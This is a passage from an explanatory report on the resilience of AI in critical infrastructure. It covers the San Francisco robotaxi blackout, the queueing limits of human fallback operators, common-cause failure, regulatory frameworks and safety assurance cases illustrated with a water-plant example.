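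Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes. The average call lasted five minutes, but one lasted 53, most of it on hold. The dispatchers were already handling about 40% more emergency calls than usual.

The city counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. SFMTA acknowledges that this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the cars from that of the blackout. The count is probably too low, because staff put emergency work ahead of paperwork. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, so stopping new trips did not immediately clear the streets.

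### What went wrong with the fallback

Several experts at first suspected the cars had lost their mobile connection to the remote assistants, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo attributed the problem to the backlog of confirmation requests, which it had introduced as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. The procedure had worked in smaller outages.

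Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety quoted by Fortune (2025), called the event an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. This fits the evidence fairly well, since each car could usually cross a dark junction. But the software also determined when a car requested help and what it did while waiting. A stopped car may be safe for its passengers but endanger a patient in an ambulance behind it.

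In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith speculated that a poor system for sorting and assigning robotaxis' requests for help could have caused longer delays than a shortage of staff alone. He also noticed robotaxis blocking one another. In such a jam, answering requests in the order they arrive may achieve little, because the car that asked first can't move until an assistant has freed the car blocking it.

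Critics also said that Waymo should have seen the problem coming. Smith and another legal scholar, Matthew Wansley, had already called for emergency plans in case remote assistants are overwhelmed. Before the December delays, dispatchers had also spent five calls and 38 minutes on the same hotline on 8 June 2025 without getting an effective response.

### Changes, regulation and repeat events in 2026

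Waymo added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also now mark an area as blacked out, so that the cars there ask for help less often. This is an improvement only if the cars make safe decisions without help.

KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), a report on a city hearing in March, says Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide. Waymo said that it could bring in more when demand rose and that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but it gave no figures for the extra staff. It would not commit to connecting its software to the city's "avoid the area" messages. A state law was due to require companies to answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds, starting in July.

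State regulators approved rules in April that let local officials keep driverless cars out of an area during an emergency, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026). San Francisco had asked for more, including compulsory emergency plans and joint exercises that grow with the size of the fleet. The proposed decision in the same proceeding, CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), covers issues such as airports and permit reinstatement but does not list emergency planning among them. The proceeding remains open.

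In August the regulator's staff approved an expansion of Waymo's service over a protest from San Diego's transit agency, which had cited the blackout. In CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), staff ruled the objection out of scope because the Department of Motor Vehicles is responsible for the cars' safety on the road. Staff had asked Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions and accepted its answer. They reviewed procedures but did not test whether the fallback could handle another surge.

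On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymos got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of charge and needed towing (The Machine Record, *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*). When a storm flooded streets on 18 November, Waymo had already reduced its fleet, and it paused the service at around 11 a.m., although one car still blocked a flooded junction and another broke down (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*). That looks like a better response, but neither event tested the changes Waymo had made for dark traffic signals. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the state's ban that month concerned a different problem, cars entering construction zones.

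### How a queue gets out of control

Suppose one control-room operator serves ten water plants, each with its own pump model. Each model makes 12 recommendations an hour, 120 in total. The models hand doubtful recommendations to the operator, who takes two minutes on each and so can handle 30 an hour. On ordinary days they hand over 5%, or six an hour. In a storm they hand over 40%, or 48 an hour, and the operator falls 18 further behind every hour.

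The critical handover rate is 25%, at which the models send exactly 30 requests an hour. Delays become long before that, because requests sometimes arrive close together. If they arrive at random, at an average of λ a minute, and each takes *s* minutes, the long-run average wait is

average wait = λ*s*² / (2(1 − λ*s*)), as long as λ*s* is below 1.

| Handover rate | Requests an hour | Wait before the operator starts |
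|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 | 15 seconds on average |
| 20% | 24 | 4 minutes on average |
| 22.5% | 27 | 9 minutes on average |
| 40% | 48 | Grows by 36 minutes every hour |

With the pump stopped and a main burst, the tank in the earlier example falls to the hospital's reserve in 20 minutes. At a handover rate of 40%, a request made just 33 minutes into the storm also has to wait 20 minutes for the operator. After four hours, 72 requests are waiting. Even if the handover rate then returns to 5%, the operator can reduce the backlog by only 24 requests an hour, so clearing it takes another three hours.

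Delays can also create more work. If each waiting request leads to one follow-up call every two hours on average, and each call takes two minutes, the backlog after four hours is about 230 instead of 72. San Francisco's dispatchers created this kind of extra work by calling repeatedly about the same stopped cars.

A test at one plant would not reveal the problem. Even at a 40% handover rate, one plant sends fewer than five requests an hour, which take the operator less than ten minutes. Average figures for all ten plants would not reveal it either, because on an ordinary day the operator has five times the capacity needed.

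A second operator would raise capacity to 60 requests an hour, enough for this storm. Discarding outdated requests would also help, since each model makes a new recommendation every five minutes. If the control room keeps only the newest request from each plant, no more than ten can be waiting, and the longest wait is about 20 minutes. But more than a third of the requests would then get no answer, so each plant also needs a safe fallback, such as following its fixed schedule.

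### When the failures have a shared cause

The storm overloads the control room because it affects all ten plants at once. If the plants share a model, data supplier or cloud service, its failure can do the same without a storm. This is common-cause failure, described earlier for instruments on one power supply, but here it affects separate organisations.

Suppose each of ten plants has a model that fails on one day in 100. If the failures are independent, five or more plants will fail on the same day less than once in 100,000 years. Now suppose that a tenth of each plant's failures (a fraction reliability engineers call the beta factor) come from a shared supplier and affect every plant. All ten then fail together on one day in 1,000, or about once every 2.7 years. The average number of plant failures is about 37 a year in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish them.

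Software that isn't AI can also fail this way. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some at hospitals and airlines. The update disrupted these organisations whether or not they depended on one another.

Buying different models should help, but perhaps less than hoped. Elliot Kim and colleagues examined more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question had three equally likely wrong answers, two independent models that both got it wrong would match only a third of the time. Models that shared a developer or design made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when they shared neither.

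The result is for language models answering test questions, so the figure doesn't carry over to pump control. It does fit the older experiments in which separately written programs failed on the same inputs. Utilities can measure the overlap themselves by running candidate models on the same simulated storms:

error overlap = share of cases in which both models are wrong / (error rate of model A × error rate of model B)

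If their errors were independent, two models that are each wrong in 200 of the same 10,000 cases would be expected to share four errors. If they share 80, that is 20 times the expected number, and the second model is a much weaker backup than you would expect from its error rate.

Sharing a supplier also has advantages. A small utility may be unable to maintain a good model alone, and a supplier that finds a fault at one plant can fix it at all ten. Suppose a shared model fails on one day in 200, while ten separate models would each fail on one day in 100. Sharing halves the total number of plant failures, but every failure now affects all ten plants. That may be a good choice for isolated towns, but it is a poor one for towns that rely on each other's water in an emergency.

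### Measuring the loss to the hospital

None of these plant-level figures measures the harm to a dependent function. Michel Bruneau and colleagues proposed a suitable measure in 2003, in a paper on how communities withstand earthquakes. If *Q*(*t*) is the quality of a service at time *t*, as a percentage of normal, the loss is

loss = ∫ (100 − *Q*(*t*)) d*t*,

from the start of the disruption at *t*₀ until full recovery at *t*₁. On a graph, this is the area between normal service and the service that people actually received.

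Suppose the hospital's water supply drops to 40% of normal, stays there for two hours and then recovers steadily over three more. The loss is 60 × 2 + ½ × 60 × 3 = 210 percentage-point hours. Having no water for 2.1 hours would give the same total, and so would a shortage of 8.75% for a whole day, which patients might not notice. The loss therefore needs to be reported with the lowest level of service.

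A minimum acceptable level makes that comparison more useful. PCAST, the US president's council of science advisers, recommended setting "minimum viable delivery objectives" for essential services. For the hospital, the minimum might be enough water pressure to supply its operating theatres and fire sprinklers. Evaluators can then measure both how much water the hospital lost and how long its supply stayed below the minimum.

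The table sets four measures beside what the public record of the blackout contains.

| Measure | How the plants would calculate it | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Lost service | Shortfall in each dependent function, summed over time | Individual delays, such as 40 minutes for an ambulance |
| Time to recovery | Time from the first shortfall until service stays within agreed limits | Waymo resumed most service the next day; no single recovery time for the streets |
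| Functions affected | Number of dependent functions that fall below their minimum | Disruption to fire, ambulance, emergency dispatch and public transport, with no agreed minimums |
| Fallback capacity | Requests the fallback can handle / requests in the worst hour | Waymo did not give the number of requests |

At the ten plants, fallback capacity is 30/48, or 63%. When it is below 100%, the queue grows for as long as the surge lasts. In San Francisco, outsiders can't calculate this figure or the total delay. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, says Waymo declined to tell the hearing how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

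The choice of measure matters. The 96% figure counts a stop as a success if the car eventually drove on, even if that took half an hour and an ambulance was behind it.

A fair loss calculation also needs an estimate of the loss without the learned system. If the hospital would have lost 150 percentage-point hours from the storm alone and actually lost 210, the models and their fallback account for 60. Estimating the 150 requires a simulation or data from a similar storm, and the city had neither for its blackout.

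### Mapping who depends on what

A dependency map lists what each function needs in order to work, who supplies it, and how long the function can continue without it. Engineers then remove one supplier at a time and follow the consequences. This is a simplified map for the pump model and its two fallbacks:

| Supplier | Pump model | Control room | Fixed schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather service | Needs it | Works without it | Works without it |
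| Cloud service | Needs it | Needs it | Works without it |
| Mobile network | Works without it | Needs it | Works without it |
| Electricity grid | Needs it | Needs it | Needs it |

The cloud service is the worrying dependency in the map, because losing it would disable both the model and the control room at all ten plants. The fixed schedule would still run, but nobody could adjust it after a burst main. Losing the grid would stop everything, so the map should also record how many hours of generator fuel each plant has. Waymo had a similar weakness in December, when the power cut that knocked out the traffic lights also affected its buildings.

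Some dependencies form loops. Pendleton and colleagues point out that the AI used to run the energy grid also depends on the grid to power its data centres. If a grid operator relies on a cloud model to restore power, and the model's data centre needs that power to run, the operator must be able to restart the grid by hand.

The hardest part is identifying the suppliers' own suppliers. The operators of two plants may buy from different companies without knowing that both resell the same model. A complete bill of materials can reveal this, but most are incomplete. The operator of a single plant also cannot see how many others use the same cloud region. PCAST therefore recommended a national observatory to study weaknesses across infrastructure, and ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, has mapped how AI infrastructure and other critical sectors depend on each other. A national map would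 also help attackers, so its owners would have to restrict access to the details.

### Exercises that hit everyone at once

Exercises show how quickly people respond to the failures that a map shows could spread. In a tabletop exercise, staff talk through what they would do in an emergency. This costs little and is good at revealing missing phone numbers or unclear authority. It is much worse at revealing overload, because saying "the operator answers the request" takes no longer for the fortieth request than for the first.

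A live exercise should therefore test the fallback under a realistic workload. The ten plants could send simulated requests to the control room and raise the handover rate from 5% until the queue starts to grow. The calculated limit is 25%, but if tired operators need three minutes for each request instead of two, capacity drops to 20 requests an hour and the limit falls to about 17%. The exercise should also include a run without the cloud service and another in which half the staff can't reach the building.

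The people who run the dependent functions also need to take part in exercises. San Francisco asked for tabletop exercises with driverless-car companies and, where needed, exercises on the road. Koopman suggested that Waymo hold mock disaster drills at its test sites and invite city officials. A drill with the fire department could measure how long it takes to clear the street after a fire engine is blocked, including time spent on hold.

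Exercises can test only the emergencies their designers anticipated. A company that had rehearsed the December blackout perfectly might still have been unprepared for July's fireworks traffic, in which cars ran out of charge. Raising the load until something breaks partly solves this problem, because it finds the fallback's limit whatever the cause of the surge.

### The Carnegie case for acting now

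In their December 2026 study for the Carnegie Endowment, Pendleton and colleagues propose applying established practices for managing risky technology to AI in critical infrastructure. They urge federal and state governments, businesses and other organisations to act before AI becomes so deeply embedded that it is expensive to change. As a precedent, they cite utilities, which began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since.

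They also expect AI to replace human labour gradually, leaving fewer people who could step in during a failure. At the ten plants, this could happen through a series of reasonable decisions. On an ordinary day, the control room has only 12 minutes of work an hour, so a manager could easily justify keeping one operator and dismissing the staff who once ran each pump by hand. The manager would see the savings in the next budget but might not notice the shortage of operators until the next big storm.

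Safeguards also cost money, and Pendleton and colleagues argue that investment in AI is now high enough to cover them. This seems more plausible for large technology companies than for a small water utility, which may have to pay for a second operator it seldom needs. Several utilities could share the cost of a reserve team, provided the team doesn't also serve another region likely to be hit by the same storm.

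## What standards, laws and assurance cases ask for

A small utility may not pay for a spare operator unless someone requires it to. Governments and standards bodies have published a lot of advice, and some law, on AI in critical functions. Together these documents cover all four criteria, but few set a pass mark, so the organization running the system usually has to choose one and justify it. A common format for that justification is an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use and setting.

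### Joint guidance for operational technology

Nine government agencies from seven countries issued joint guidance on AI in operational technology in December 2025. The agencies, led by CISA and ASD's ACSC, advise operators to consider whether an established technology would do the job before turning to a more complex AI system.

Operators who go ahead should make sure the AI can "fail gracefully without disrupting critical operations". They need a way to return control to conventional automation or to people, and their existing safety procedures should include steps for bypassing or replacing the AI. They should also set thresholds for going back to a non-AI system, such as a minimum level of performance or safety for the AI's outputs. The water plant could return to its fixed pumping schedule after any day when the model's average forecast error exceeds 6 centimetres, the limit on the control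 chart described earlier.

The agencies are strictest about large language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because such models may be unreliable and can invent plausible facts. The advice does not rule out using a language model to summarise alarms for an operator, but summarising is hard to keep separate from deciding in a busy control room. If the operator has time only for the alarms that the model ranks highest, the model is in effect making a safety decision.

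The guidance sets no safety thresholds of its own. Its worked example, a tool for predicting generator failures, has precise business targets such as 25% less downtime, but requires only that false alarms be "rare". The guidance is voluntary, but a utility can make parts of it binding on a supplier by contract. The agencies suggest terms that require the supplier to describe every AI feature, report any sign that the AI can give improper advice, and let the operator switch features off.

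### NIST's plans

NIST plans to adapt its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework to US critical infrastructure, in a profile that Sheh and Stanley (2026) announced in *Concept Note*. They list graceful degradation, fail-safe operation, resistance to attack and auditable reasons for recommendations among the profile's topics. One of their examples, an optimisation system that degrades gracefully and visibly while alerting its human supervisors, is close to the pump model.

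The note contains no requirements or test methods. On the accompanying web page, *Concept Note* (last updated on 7 April 2026), NIST invites operators and suppliers to join a group that will comment on the work. On 9 December NIST (2026) released a draft successor to the framework behind the profile for public comment. The draft is called SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, where SI stands for "super intelligence". NIST's draft taxonomy of attacks, described earlier, defines terms but sets no pass marks.

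US bank examiners already have their own framework from the OCC (2026), which supervises national banks. It has separate headings for operational resilience, testing, auditability and independent challenge.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act is binding, but most of its technical requirements apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the rules on robustness apply only to these systems.

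*Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires a high-risk system to be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it operates. It lists minimum contents only for certain biometric systems, so the supplier of a pump model would have to decide which events are relevant. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company compliance page, gives six months as the minimum time operators must keep the logs. That is short for slow faults, because if a model picked up a false pattern one summer and acted on it the next, the plant could already have deleted the first summer's logs without breaking this rule.

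Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the supplier must design the system so that the people overseeing it can detect anomalies, override its output, stop it in a safe state, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* examines the uneven division of responsibility for this bias between suppliers and operators. A supplier can put a warning on the screen, but the plant using the system decides how many recommendations each person has to check.

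*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) addresses the practical difficulty of checking whether human oversight is effective. An inspector can easily confirm that a stop button exists, but needs to run a drill to find out whether operators would press it in time.

Article 15 covers robustness and security. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, which suppliers may achieve with backup or fail-safe plans. Suppliers must also take measures against data poisoning "where appropriate". If a system keeps learning in use, they must reduce the risk that its own biased outputs become inputs for later decisions, as could happen when a pump model retrains on tank levels produced by its own advice.

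Suppliers must declare how accurate the system is, but the Act sets no minimum. It leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Some regulators have added practical advice. For example, the robustness guide from AESIA, Spain's AI agency, has sections on backup plans and on systems that continue to learn.

### Would the pump model be high-risk?

The Act's critical-infrastructure category covers AI that serves as a "safety component" in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. In July 2026 the European Union amended the definition of that term through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. A system used solely for non-safety purposes, such as optimising performance, is no longer a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The pump model is meant to save electricity,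 but it may still count as a safety component because its failure could leave a hospital short of water.

In the European Commission's examples, an AI pressure sensor for drinking water is high-risk, but an AI that forecasts electricity demand is not, because separate systems handle the core safety functions. By that reasoning, a pump model with an independent low-level switch might fall outside the high-risk rules. A plant with a good fallback would then have a weaker legal duty to test its model, and the Act would not require anyone to test the fallback, although other laws on water supply might.

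According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald on the Commission's draft guidelines, the rules for this category apply only if the operator also has official status as a "critical entity" under a separate directive. Two plants could therefore run the same model in the same way, and only one would have to comply.

According to the law firm Cooley (2026), the Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk requirements were due to start for critical infrastructure. The requirements now start on 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. They were delayed mainly because the technical standards for demonstrating compliance were not ready.

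Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The exemption applies to a whole type of system, so a supplier that lawfully sells one unit of a pump controller in November 2027 can keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements. It is unclear whether monthly retraining would count as a significant change.

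The Omnibus exempts AI in machinery from the Act's main requirements and obliges the Commission to add corresponding requirements to machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. The Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it makes rules for civil aviation.

Other laws regulate the companies that develop the most capable models. Illinois passed the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Such an audit could reassure a plant that rents one of these models, but it would not examine how the plant uses the model.

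### Functional-safety and sector standards

Functional-safety standards do set numerical limits on failure rates. IEC 61508, which also defines diagnostic coverage, has four integrity levels. For equipment in continuous use, the least demanding level allows fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours (about 11 years). Showing this from operating experience alone, at 95% confidence, would take 34 years without a dangerous failure, by the rule of three. The standard also recommends against using AI to correct faults at any level above the lowest.

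ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, relates AI to these older standards. It classifies AI by its role and by how well existing methods can assure it. The pump model with an independent low-level switch would probably have an intermediate role, because it is outside the safety function but can make the switch act more often. A learned monitor that triggers the fallback would be part of the safety function, so it would need stronger assurance than the model it monitors. The report only gives advice, but ISO and IEC planned to include requirements in its successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440.

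ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. Manufacturers who follow it derive safety requirements for the AI from those for the vehicle, analyse their data sets for faults that could affect safety, monitor the AI in use, and write an assurance argument. UL 4600, an American standard for driverless cars and other autonomous products, goes further by centring the evaluation on the safety case. It lists many hazards and faults for the case to cover. An independent assessor checks the case, but the developer chooses the safety targets. The main author of UL 4600 was Philip Koopman, who later commented on the San Francisco blackout.

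EASA, the European aviation safety agency, published guidance in 2024 for AI that assists people or works in a team with them. It asks developers for "learning assurance", meaning documented checks on the data, the training and the finished model. Aviation's existing targets still apply. For large aircraft, a catastrophic failure must have an average probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour, a level that Littlewood and Strigini showed testing alone cannot establish. In late 2025 the agency proposed turning its guidance into formal specifications.

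| Framework | Diagnosability | Auditability | Poisoning | Graceful failure | Sets a number? | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA and ASD's ACSC | Detect anomalies and drift | Log inputs, outputs and times | Protect data; watch for manipulation | Return to non-AI control below a threshold | No | No |
| Sheh and Stanley (planned profile) | Monitor for conditions outside the verified range | Traceable reasons for advice | Resistance to attack at every stage | Degrade gracefully and alert people | Not yet | No |
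| EU AI Act | Overseers can detect anomalies | Automatic logs | Countermeasures where appropriate | Safe stop; backup plans optional | Six months for logs, none for performance | Yes, for high-risk systems from the dates above |
| IEC 61508 | Diagnostic coverage | Documentation and independent assessment | Mostly left to security standards | Reach or keep a safe state | Yes, for dangerous failures | Only through laws or contracts |
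| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Supervise the AI's behaviour | Consider transparency | Consider malicious inputs | Backup functions and limits on outputs | No | No |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety analysis; monitoring in use | Assurance argument | Analyse data-set faults | Protective design around the AI | No general pass mark | Only through laws or contracts |
| UL 4600 | Fault detection; safety indicators | Safety case and independent assessment | Security plan | Plan for degraded operation | Developer chooses | Only through laws or contracts |
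| EASA guidance | Monitor inputs and outputs | Record data for investigations | Assess AI-specific security risks | Limit the effects of remaining risks | Existing aviation targets | Through certification of each product |

### Why there are so few pass marks

This is partly because the science is incomplete. The National Academies concluded in 2025 that using machine learning safely in physical systems requires a new engineering discipline. Machine-learning researchers usually start with existing data, while safety engineers start by specifying what the data must contain. Researchers have made progress in proving properties of neural networks, but they mostly test their methods on small images. The committee judged that these methods were orders of magnitude behind the most advanced perception models, and saw no feasible way to scale them to give meaningful guarantees for large language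 models.

The committee recommends public benchmarks that divide a task into scenarios and state how severe the harm could be in each. Developers would have to keep the risk (probability multiplied by harm) below a limit across a range of assumptions about how often each scenario occurs. A pump model that did well on ordinary days would not pass if it failed whenever a water main burst on a hot evening. Few public data sets of this kind exist.

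A single pass mark would be a bad idea even with better science, because the acceptable failure rate depends on how heavily others rely on the system.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and doubts

An assurance case has a claim, evidence for it, and an argument that connects them. "The test produced no harmful recommendations" is evidence. It supports the claim "the model will be safe this summer" only with an argument that the test conditions resembled this summer's.

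A defeater is a doubt that would defeat the claim if it proved true. It can contradict the claim directly (the tank may have run low last August), break the argument (the test may have included no hot evenings) or weaken the evidence (half the log may be missing). The writers of the case should list each defeater they can think of and either answer it or admit that they don't have an answer.

Setting out the structure also shows how uncertainty adds up. Suppose the main claim needs five supporting claims, each with a 95% chance of being true. If nobody knows how the doubts are related, the chance that all five are true could be as low as 75%, because the 5% doubts add up if no two of the claims can be false together. Proving one of the five beyond doubt raises that minimum only to 80%. To guarantee at least 95% overall, the plant would need 99% for each. An operator who spends the whole testing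 budget on the model's accuracy may therefore add very little confidence in the main claim.

### A short case for the water plant

AMLAS, published in 2021 by Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York, is a method for building the part of a safety case that deals with a learned component. Each of its six stages produces evidence and an argument. Suppose the plant's main claim is that, from June to August, the pump model's advice will not cause the tank to fall below the 400 cubic metres that the hospital needs.

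The plant uses the Simplex design described earlier, in which a simple rule runs the pump at full speed when the tank is low. The rule takes over at 800 cubic metres, which is the 760 calculated earlier plus 40 for a possible sensor error of 20 centimetres.

| AMLAS stage | Supporting claim | Evidence | Doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The model controls only the pump speed, and the rule can always override it | Wiring diagrams, override tests | One fault disables both the model and the rule |
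| 2. Safety requirements | "Never advise 'lower' below 900 cubic metres" is strict enough to keep calls on the rule rare | Calculations from past demand | Demand exceeds the past maximum |
| 3. Data | The records are accurate and include enough hot evenings | Sensor calibrations, an independent level measurement | A constant offset passed the screening |
| 4. Training | A simpler model would not do as well, and repeated training gives similar advice | Comparisons between models, training logs | The supplier's original model has a backdoor |
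| 5. Verification | The model meets the requirement on cases its developers never saw | Simulated hot evenings | The simulation contains the same false pattern as the records |
| 6. Deployment | The rule takes over in time, and staff notice when it does | Injected faults, unannounced drills | The sensor error exceeds 20 centimetres |

Under the Simplex design, the main claim, which is about safety, depends little on how often the model is right. The plant can support it with tank calculations and tests of the switch, which are much easier to obtain than decades of failure-free operation. Stages 2 to 5 mostly support a second claim, that the model saves electricity without triggering the rule too often.

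The threshold assumes that demand never exceeds 24 cubic metres a minute, but in the earlier example a burst main raises the outflow from its usual 10 to 30. Suppose that during a burst the sensor reads just over 800 when the tank really holds 760, and the model stops the pump until the next check. Five minutes later the tank holds 610. The rule then runs the pump at full speed, which adds 20 cubic metres a minute, but the tank still loses 10 a minute and reaches the hospital's reserve 21 minutes later. If drills show that staff sometimes take 30 minutes to shut off a burst main, the claim is false.

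Raising the threshold to 890 would cover a burst on an ordinary day. A burst on a hot evening could push the outflow to 44 cubic metres a minute, which would require a threshold of 1,380, more than the 1,000 that the tank held in the earlier example. The plant can't honestly make the claim for that situation, so it has to exclude the situation in writing and tell the hospital, or pay for a faster way to shut off a burst, such as automatic valves. Preparing the assurance case revealed a gap that another year of testing the model would probably have missed.

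Hawkins and colleagues designed AMLAS mainly for models that engineers train offline, before use. If the plant retrains its model every month, it has to repeat at least stages 3 to 5 each time. AMLAS also relies on an earlier safety analysis of the whole plant, so a hazard missing from that analysis would probably be missing from the assurance case too.

### When the criteria conflict

The National Academies found that neither researchers nor practitioners understand well how improving one quality of a system affects the others. Abstention, for example, reduces availability. Suppose each alarm from the pump model's monitor puts the pump on its fixed schedule for an hour. At the 95% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate used earlier, the monitor catches about 100 of the year's 105 faulty recommendations, but if alarms come at random, the model is unavailable about 12% of the time.

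If the plant lowers the threshold to catch 99% of faults, and the false-alarm rate rises to 5%, the monitor catches 104 faults, but the model is out of action 47% of the time. Catching four more faults could be worth that if each would endanger the hospital. If the low-level rule would have stopped all four anyway, the plant has given up much of its electricity saving for very little benefit.

Retraining a model every month lets it adapt to changes such as a new housing estate, but each update gives an attacker another chance to insert corrupted records and restarts the count of failure-free operation. Freezing the model avoids both problems, but its forecasts go out of date. Retraining on a fixed date and testing the new version before release is a reasonable compromise for a town that changes slowly.

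Auditability can conflict with security. Auditors need detailed records, but CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that collecting operational data in one place can help an attacker plan a more precise attack on the equipment. On-site inspection and published hashes, both described earlier, reduce that risk.

To settle such conflicts, the plant should set a minimum score for each criterion, based on what the hospital can tolerate, and compare cost and efficiency only among systems that meet every minimum. Averaging the scores is a poor method because a system that scores 10 out of 10 on three criteria and 0 for graceful failure averages 7.5, which beats a system that scores 7 on all four.

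### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod inquiry

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People trying to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and to read ambiguous evidence in the system's favour. She recommended that engineers concentrate on how the system could cause harm.

A well-documented accident illustrates her objection. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe. The aircraft's safety case, completed the year before, was meant to find such hazards. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

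Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. The case described fuel leaks in the relevant area as improbable, although leaks were common across the fleet. About 40% of the hazards were still open when the contractor handed over its work, and the independent adviser supported the sign-off without checking the work properly.

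The inquiry is strong evidence that a safety case can fail in the way Leveson describes, but it can't show how often this happens, because nobody holds an inquiry when a safety case prevents a fire. Some of the failures were also due to incompetence, which could have undermined any method. Still, it would be just as tempting at the water plant to assume that a long clean record proves safety.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases" and make them short, proportionate and easy to understand, with the operator doing more of the work. A short case is easier to challenge, and the operator usually knows which parts of the system fail.

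Another reply is to organise the case around doubts. In eliminative argumentation, which John Goodenough and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University, confidence in a claim grows as engineers identify reasons it might be false and rule them out. The plant would report that it had answered, say, nine of its 12 doubts and list the other three. This makes open questions harder to hide, but the count alone means little because a biased team could pad the list with easy doubts or overlook the one that matters.

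The plant could also ask someone whose interests differ from the supplier's to look for doubts, such as an engineer from the hospital, who has more reason to ask about burst mains. But the Nimrod's adviser was also independent, so the plant should test its reviewers too. As in the blind audits described earlier, it could insert a few mistakes into a copy of the case, such as a threshold calculated for the wrong tank, and count how many the reviewers find. Little experimental evidence exists on how well reviewers find such mistakes, or on whether listing doubts helps them.
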